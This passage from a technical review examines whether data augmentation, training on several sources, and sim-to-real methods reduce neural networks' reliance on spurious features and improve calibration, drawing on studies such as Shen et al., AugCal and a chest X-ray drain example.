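Adversarial training more than halved the network's calibration error. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites a finding by Moayeri and colleagues that adversarial training makes networks rely more on spurious features, meaning ones that accompany an object without being part of it. If this network also does so, its calibration improved even as it relied more on spurious features. But it may simply have been less confident because it fitted the training data less closely, as its low accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs suggests.

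The comparison has other limitations. Erichson and colleagues used publicly available networks, which may differ in ways other than augmentation. They didn't vary width in the calibration tests, so the results can't show that augmentation offsets an effect of capacity. They also didn't measure which features the networks used.

Researchers can measure this, at least roughly. One common test uses images with conflicting cues, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. The network's shape bias is

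$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}},$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ count the images that it classifies by shape and by texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) points out that the textures in these images often contain traces of shape, so the score isn't a clean measure. But it would at least show whether the better-calibrated networks in the table relied less on texture. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that training data and augmentation can affect texture bias as much as architecture does.

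It is also unclear whether larger networks depend more on source-specific features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) cites evidence that excess parameters can strengthen spurious correlations, but only when training gives extra weight to rare groups, such as boats on green backgrounds. *Corner Cases* cites work in which more accurate models relied less on backgrounds. Since larger networks are often more accurate, this is some evidence against the idea that networks use their capacity to learn source-specific features.

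### Making a misleading feature harder to learn

*Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) explains how augmentation could wash out a feature. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network can learn to detect grass and then memorise the few cows that stand on sand. If the photographs are black and white, blurring them removes most of the fine texture of grass but leaves the outline of the cow. Grass becomes harder to learn, and the network learns to detect the cow instead.

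In this account, once the network classifies a training image correctly by a clear margin, that image has little further influence on the weights. The features the network learns first can therefore prevent it from learning others.

Shen and colleagues work this out for two classes and a small convolutional network. Each image contains one of $K$ genuine features, such as a cow facing right or a cow facing left, and a patch of random noise that occurs in no other image. Let $\rho_k$ be the share of the $n$ training images that contain feature $k$, and let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise. The constant $q$, at least 3, describes how weakly the network responds to faint signals. Leaving out constant factors, the time needed to learn feature $k$ is proportional to $1/\rho_k$, and the time needed to memorise an image by its noise is proportional to $n/\sigma^q$. The network therefore learns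 the feature before it memorises the images only if

$$\rho_k > \frac{\sigma^q}{n}.$$

In this model, augmentation turns each feature into all the others, as mirroring turns right-facing cows into left-facing ones. Each feature then appears in $1/K$ of the images. Augmentation also increases the number of images from $n$ to $nK$, which lowers the threshold to $\sigma^q/(nK)$.

For example, with 1,000 images and $\sigma^q = 100$, the threshold is 10%. If 95% of the cows face right, the network learns right-facing cows and memorises the 50 images of left-facing ones. Adding mirrored copies gives 2,000 images, half of them facing each way, and lowers the threshold to 5%, so the network learns both. Shen and colleagues prove that, without augmentation, a network of this kind can classify every training image correctly and still get nearly half of the new images with rare features wrong. With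 augmentation, it makes almost no mistakes.

These theorems are about accuracy, but they also have implications for confidence. Without augmentation, the noise in a new image of a left-facing cow hardly resembles anything the network has memorised, so the network's score is close to zero and its confidence is close to 50%. Since it is right about half the time, it is roughly calibrated on these images. It could become overconfident later if further training scaled up all its scores. But at the point the theorems describe, augmentation makes the network justifiably more confident about left-facing cows.

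Grass, unlike random noise, recurs. Shen and colleagues argue, without fully proving it, that the network learns a recurring feature faster the more its frequency differs between the two classes.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. They added a row of random pixels to some of the training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. The test images had no such row, so a network that relied on it would do badly. In one version of training, the row moved up or down by up to two pixels each epoch, and nothing else in the image changed.

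For two of the three pairs of starting positions, the rows for cats and dogs stayed in separate halves of the image even after moving, so the row was still just as good a clue to the class. Moving it still raised test accuracy, apparently because the row had become harder to learn. Ordinary random crops, which shift the whole image, could raise accuracy further.

This is good evidence that augmentation can weaken a network's reliance on a source-specific feature, since only that feature changed. Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, report a similar effect with more realistic images. They find the regions that wrongly influence a classifier and generate new training images based on them, which reduces the classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so their experiment doesn't show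 whether weakening this reliance also reduces overconfidence.

Another of their experiments supports a different explanation, that augmentation may prevent overconfidence just by acting as extra data. They built training sets of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixing distinct photographs with augmented copies, and kept each set fixed throughout training. When at least half of the images were distinct, an augmented copy improved accuracy almost as much as a new photograph did. Carrell and colleagues had found that a network trained on new images in every epoch stayed well calibrated. Augmentation may have the same effect if augmented copies can replace new images for calibration as well as for accuracy.

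### Learning more features instead of fewer

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar-sounding conclusion with an important difference in *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization*. (The first author is not the Li of AGVBench or of the background study above.) In their model, each of $k$ classes has two features, either of which is enough to identify it, such as an aeroplane's nose and tail. Most images show both features, and a few show only one.

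Ordinary training learns only one of each class's two features, and the random starting weights determine which one. The network can then classify images that show both features, but it is wrong about half the time on test images that show only one, because it may have learned the other.

Random crops, colour changes and Cutout sometimes hide a feature. If a crop removes the nose, the network can classify the aeroplane only by its tail, so it has to learn both features to lower its loss. Li and colleagues measure how strongly the network responds to feature $l$ of class $i$ by adding up the positive matches between that feature and the network's filters, $\Phi_{i,l}$. They prove that, with this kind of augmentation,

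$$\Phi_{i,1} \ge \Omega(\log k) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi_{i,2} \ge \Omega(\log k),$$

which means that both responses grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. With ordinary training, only one of them does, and the other shrinks towards zero as the number of classes grows.

The augmented network therefore ends up with more features, whereas washing-out would leave it with fewer. The theorem assumes that both features are genuine, but the same argument applies if a cow's second feature is grass rather than, say, its horns, as long as grass predicts "cow" in the training data. A crop that removes the cow but keeps the grass and the label "cow" would push the network to learn grass. Hiding parts of images can thus strengthen or weaken a source-specific feature, depending on which parts are hidden.

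Li and colleagues also analyse augmentation that mixes images. They let $C_2$ be the amount by which mixing weakens an image's own features and $C_3$ the amount by which it strengthens those of other classes, and prove that

$$\Phi_i^{\text{mix}} \ge \frac{0.6}{0.6 - C_2 - C_3}\, \Phi_i^{\text{ordinary}},$$

where $\Phi_i$ is the total response to both features of class $i$. If $C_2 = 0.2$ and $C_3 = 0.1$, the response at least doubles. The network has to respond more strongly because the features in its training images are fainter. On unmixed images, a stronger response should mean higher scores and more confidence. In experiments, however, mixup usually makes networks less confident.

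The discrepancy probably comes from how the theorem treats labels. Li and colleagues show that mixup's loss stays the same if each blend gets the hard label of its first image and the mixing proportion comes from a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\alpha$. When $\alpha = 1$, the first image has the smaller share in a quarter of the blends. A blend of 70% dog and 30% cat gets the label "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. On average this has the same effect as a soft label, so it penalises near-certain predictions just as much.

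But the theorem assumes that an image's own features always remain stronger than those mixed in. This excludes blends that carry the label of the image with the smaller share, and without them little keeps confidence down. The remaining case resembles the experiment in which Thulasidasan and colleagues gave each blend the hard label of the image with the larger share, and that version lacked the calibration benefit of full mixup. The theorem may therefore explain why mixing improves accuracy, but it doesn't explain how mixup lowers confidence.

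They likewise report only accuracy for their experiments. A 121-layer DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 73.8% with ordinary training, 75.6% with mixup, 77.6% with Cutout, 77.8% with random crops and 79.2% with CutMix.

### Training on several sources

Training on several sources also makes source-specific features unreliable. For example, grass stops predicting cows if half the training images are drawings on white paper. In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied networks applied to a new source without further training. They used Office-Home, which has about 15,600 images of 65 kinds of object in four styles: clip art, artistic images, product pictures and ordinary photographs. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on one style and tested it on another. In the *Supplementary Materials*, they also trained on three styles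 and tested on the fourth.

The table compares the two. In the ECE columns headed "one style" and "three styles", the temperature comes from held-out images in the training styles. In the last column, the network again trains on one style, but the temperature comes from two styles used for neither training nor testing.

| Test style | Accuracy, one style | Accuracy, three styles | ECE, one style | ECE, three styles | ECE, one style, temperature from two others |
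|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 62.3% | 75.6% | 6.1% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Product pictures | 60.1% | 73.7% | 6.9% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Art | 45.8% | 59.2% | 10.8% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| Clip art | 38.0% | 45.0% | 18.0% | 16.0% | 10.0% |

Training on three styles instead of one lowered ECE for every test style, but not by making the networks more cautious. Accuracy rose by 7 to 14 points, more than ECE fell. Average confidence must have risen for photographs and product pictures, because the ranges consistent with the one-style and three-style results do not overlap. For photographs, it was at most 68% after training on one style and at least 72% after training on three. The three-style networks also had about three times as many training images, so the benefit may come from quantity as much as from variety.

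The last column shows how much a better temperature can lower ECE without any change in features. The borrowed temperature gave an average ECE of 6.8% over the four styles, compared with 7.0% for training on three styles and 10.5% for training on one. Training on three styles gave a lower ECE than the borrowed temperature on photographs and product pictures, but a higher one on art and clip art. A low ECE on a new source is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using source-specific features.

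A second experiment in the supplement comes closer to testing the features themselves. Gong and colleagues collected images from ten maps of the video game StarCraft II and trained networks to recognise six formations of units. They compared ordinary training with a method designed to produce features that carry over from one map to another. This method cut ECE from 23.4% to 11.6% on maps the networks had not seen.

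Better features may also have raised accuracy, which they don't report for this experiment. But the advantage remained when they fitted the temperature on the test maps themselves, with an ECE of 3.0% compared with 5.2%. Since the best temperature had already corrected the overall level of confidence in both cases, the features probably had a separate effect on calibration. However, the method changed the training algorithm rather than augmenting the data.

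### From simulated to real images

Simulators can produce labelled training images cheaply, but the images don't look quite real. Anything peculiar to the simulator is a source-specific feature, so these images are a natural test of whether augmentation washes such features out. *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on labelled simulated images and unlabelled real ones, then measured calibration on real images. The two tasks were labelling every pixel in street scenes and recognising objects in 12 classes.

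The AugCal paper compared two additions to training: PASTA, an augmentation method designed for simulated images, and a loss term that penalises the difference between average confidence and accuracy on those images. The AugCal method combines both.

| Addition to training | Street scenes, overlap with correct labels | Street scenes, ECE | Objects, accuracy | Objects, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 5.3% | 92.5% | 7.7% |
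| Augmentation | 67.6% | 4.3% | 92.7% | 9.5% |
| Calibration loss | 68.7% | 4.0% | 91.6% | 7.3% |
| Both (AugCal) | 70.3% | 3.4% | 92.9% | 6.8% |

Augmentation alone lowered ECE on street scenes and raised it on objects, although the second result has a standard error of 2.0 points and could be chance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested whether augmentation made simulated images more like real ones, by passing both through a trained network and measuring the distance between their features. PASTA reduced this distance by 10% for street scenes and 13% for objects, but calibration clearly improved only for street scenes. Because the distance compares images, it doesn't show whether networks trained on the augmented images used different features.

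They motivate AugCal with an upper limit on the calibration loss for real images:

$$\text{loss on real images} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_2\bigl(P_{\text{real}} \,\|\, P_{\text{sim}}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\bigl[\text{loss}^2\bigr].$$

The quantity $d_2$ measures how much the real images differ from the simulated ones. Augmentation is meant to reduce this term, and the calibration loss is meant to reduce the other. But $d_2$ is 1 even when the two kinds of image have identical distributions, so the bound can never be lower than 0.5. The measured calibration errors were all below 0.1, so the inequality can't explain the differences in the table, though it may have suggested a useful method.

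Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that networks that transferred better to real images tended to be more confident in their remaining mistakes. For street scenes, a stronger training method without AugCal raised the overlap score from 65.7% to 75.6% and lowered ECE from 5.3% to 2.9%, but average confidence in wrong predictions rose from 83% to 90%. Features that transfer better can improve overall calibration without reducing confidence in wrong predictions.

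### Measuring reliance and calibration in the same models

Testing the washing-out idea properly requires measuring feature reliance and calibration in the same models. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, measured both in five language models on eight text-classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that contributed most to it were also strongly associated with the predicted label in the dataset, as an exclamation mark might be with positive reviews. They conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, the opposite of what one would expect from the washing-out idea.

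Their results are less consistent than this suggests. In a task about grammatical sentences, BERT used shortcuts in more of its predictions than DeBERTa (67% versus 54%) but had a lower ECE (0.11 versus 0.22). When the models classified questions, however, BERT had the highest share of shortcut predictions (97%) and by far the highest ECE (0.39). The measure also counts some good evidence as shortcuts, such as the word "awesome" in a positive review.

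A model that relies on shortcuts can still be well calibrated on test data from the same source as its training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves a related trade-off for test loss, which implies that relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data from the original source.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied a change of source using networks trained to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, which is often visible in the image, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. In the training data, drains appeared in 75% of the images with a collapsed lung and 25% of the images without. In the test data, drains were equally common in both classes.

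Suppose that half of the training images show a collapsed lung and that a network predicts from the drain alone. It will predict a 75% risk for images with a drain and a 25% risk for the others, which are the correct rates for the training source. In the test data, the true risk is 50% in both groups, so the prediction is too high with a drain and too low without one. Kina and Petersen call this overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in the other, because they are referring to the predicted risk of disease. If confidence means the probability of the predicted class, the network is overconfident in both groups, because it is 75% confident but right only half the time.

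This is a clear case of a source-specific feature causing overconfidence, but Kina and Petersen corrected the overconfidence without removing the feature. They recalibrated a trained DenseNet's predictions separately for images with and without a drain, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. In the simple example, this divides the odds of disease by three when there is a drain and multiplies them by three when there isn't, which brings both predictions to 50%.

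They then tested the DenseNet on images where the drain is misleading, which show either a collapsed lung without a drain or a drain without a collapsed lung. Before the correction, the network gave a random image with a collapsed lung a higher risk score than a random image without a collapsed lung only 23% of the time. Afterwards, this rose to 73%. On images where the drain is a helpful clue, the figure fell from over 99% to 73%. The network had learned something about the disease as well as the drain, but the drain's effect on its scores had obscured this.

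The correction requires knowing whether each new image contains a drain. The test set had only 100 images, although the figures are averages over ten training runs. Kina and Petersen did not include image augmentation among the remedies they compared. Digitally adding drains to some training images and erasing them from others would make the drain uninformative. Measuring calibration in both groups afterwards would directly test whether augmentation washes out the feature.
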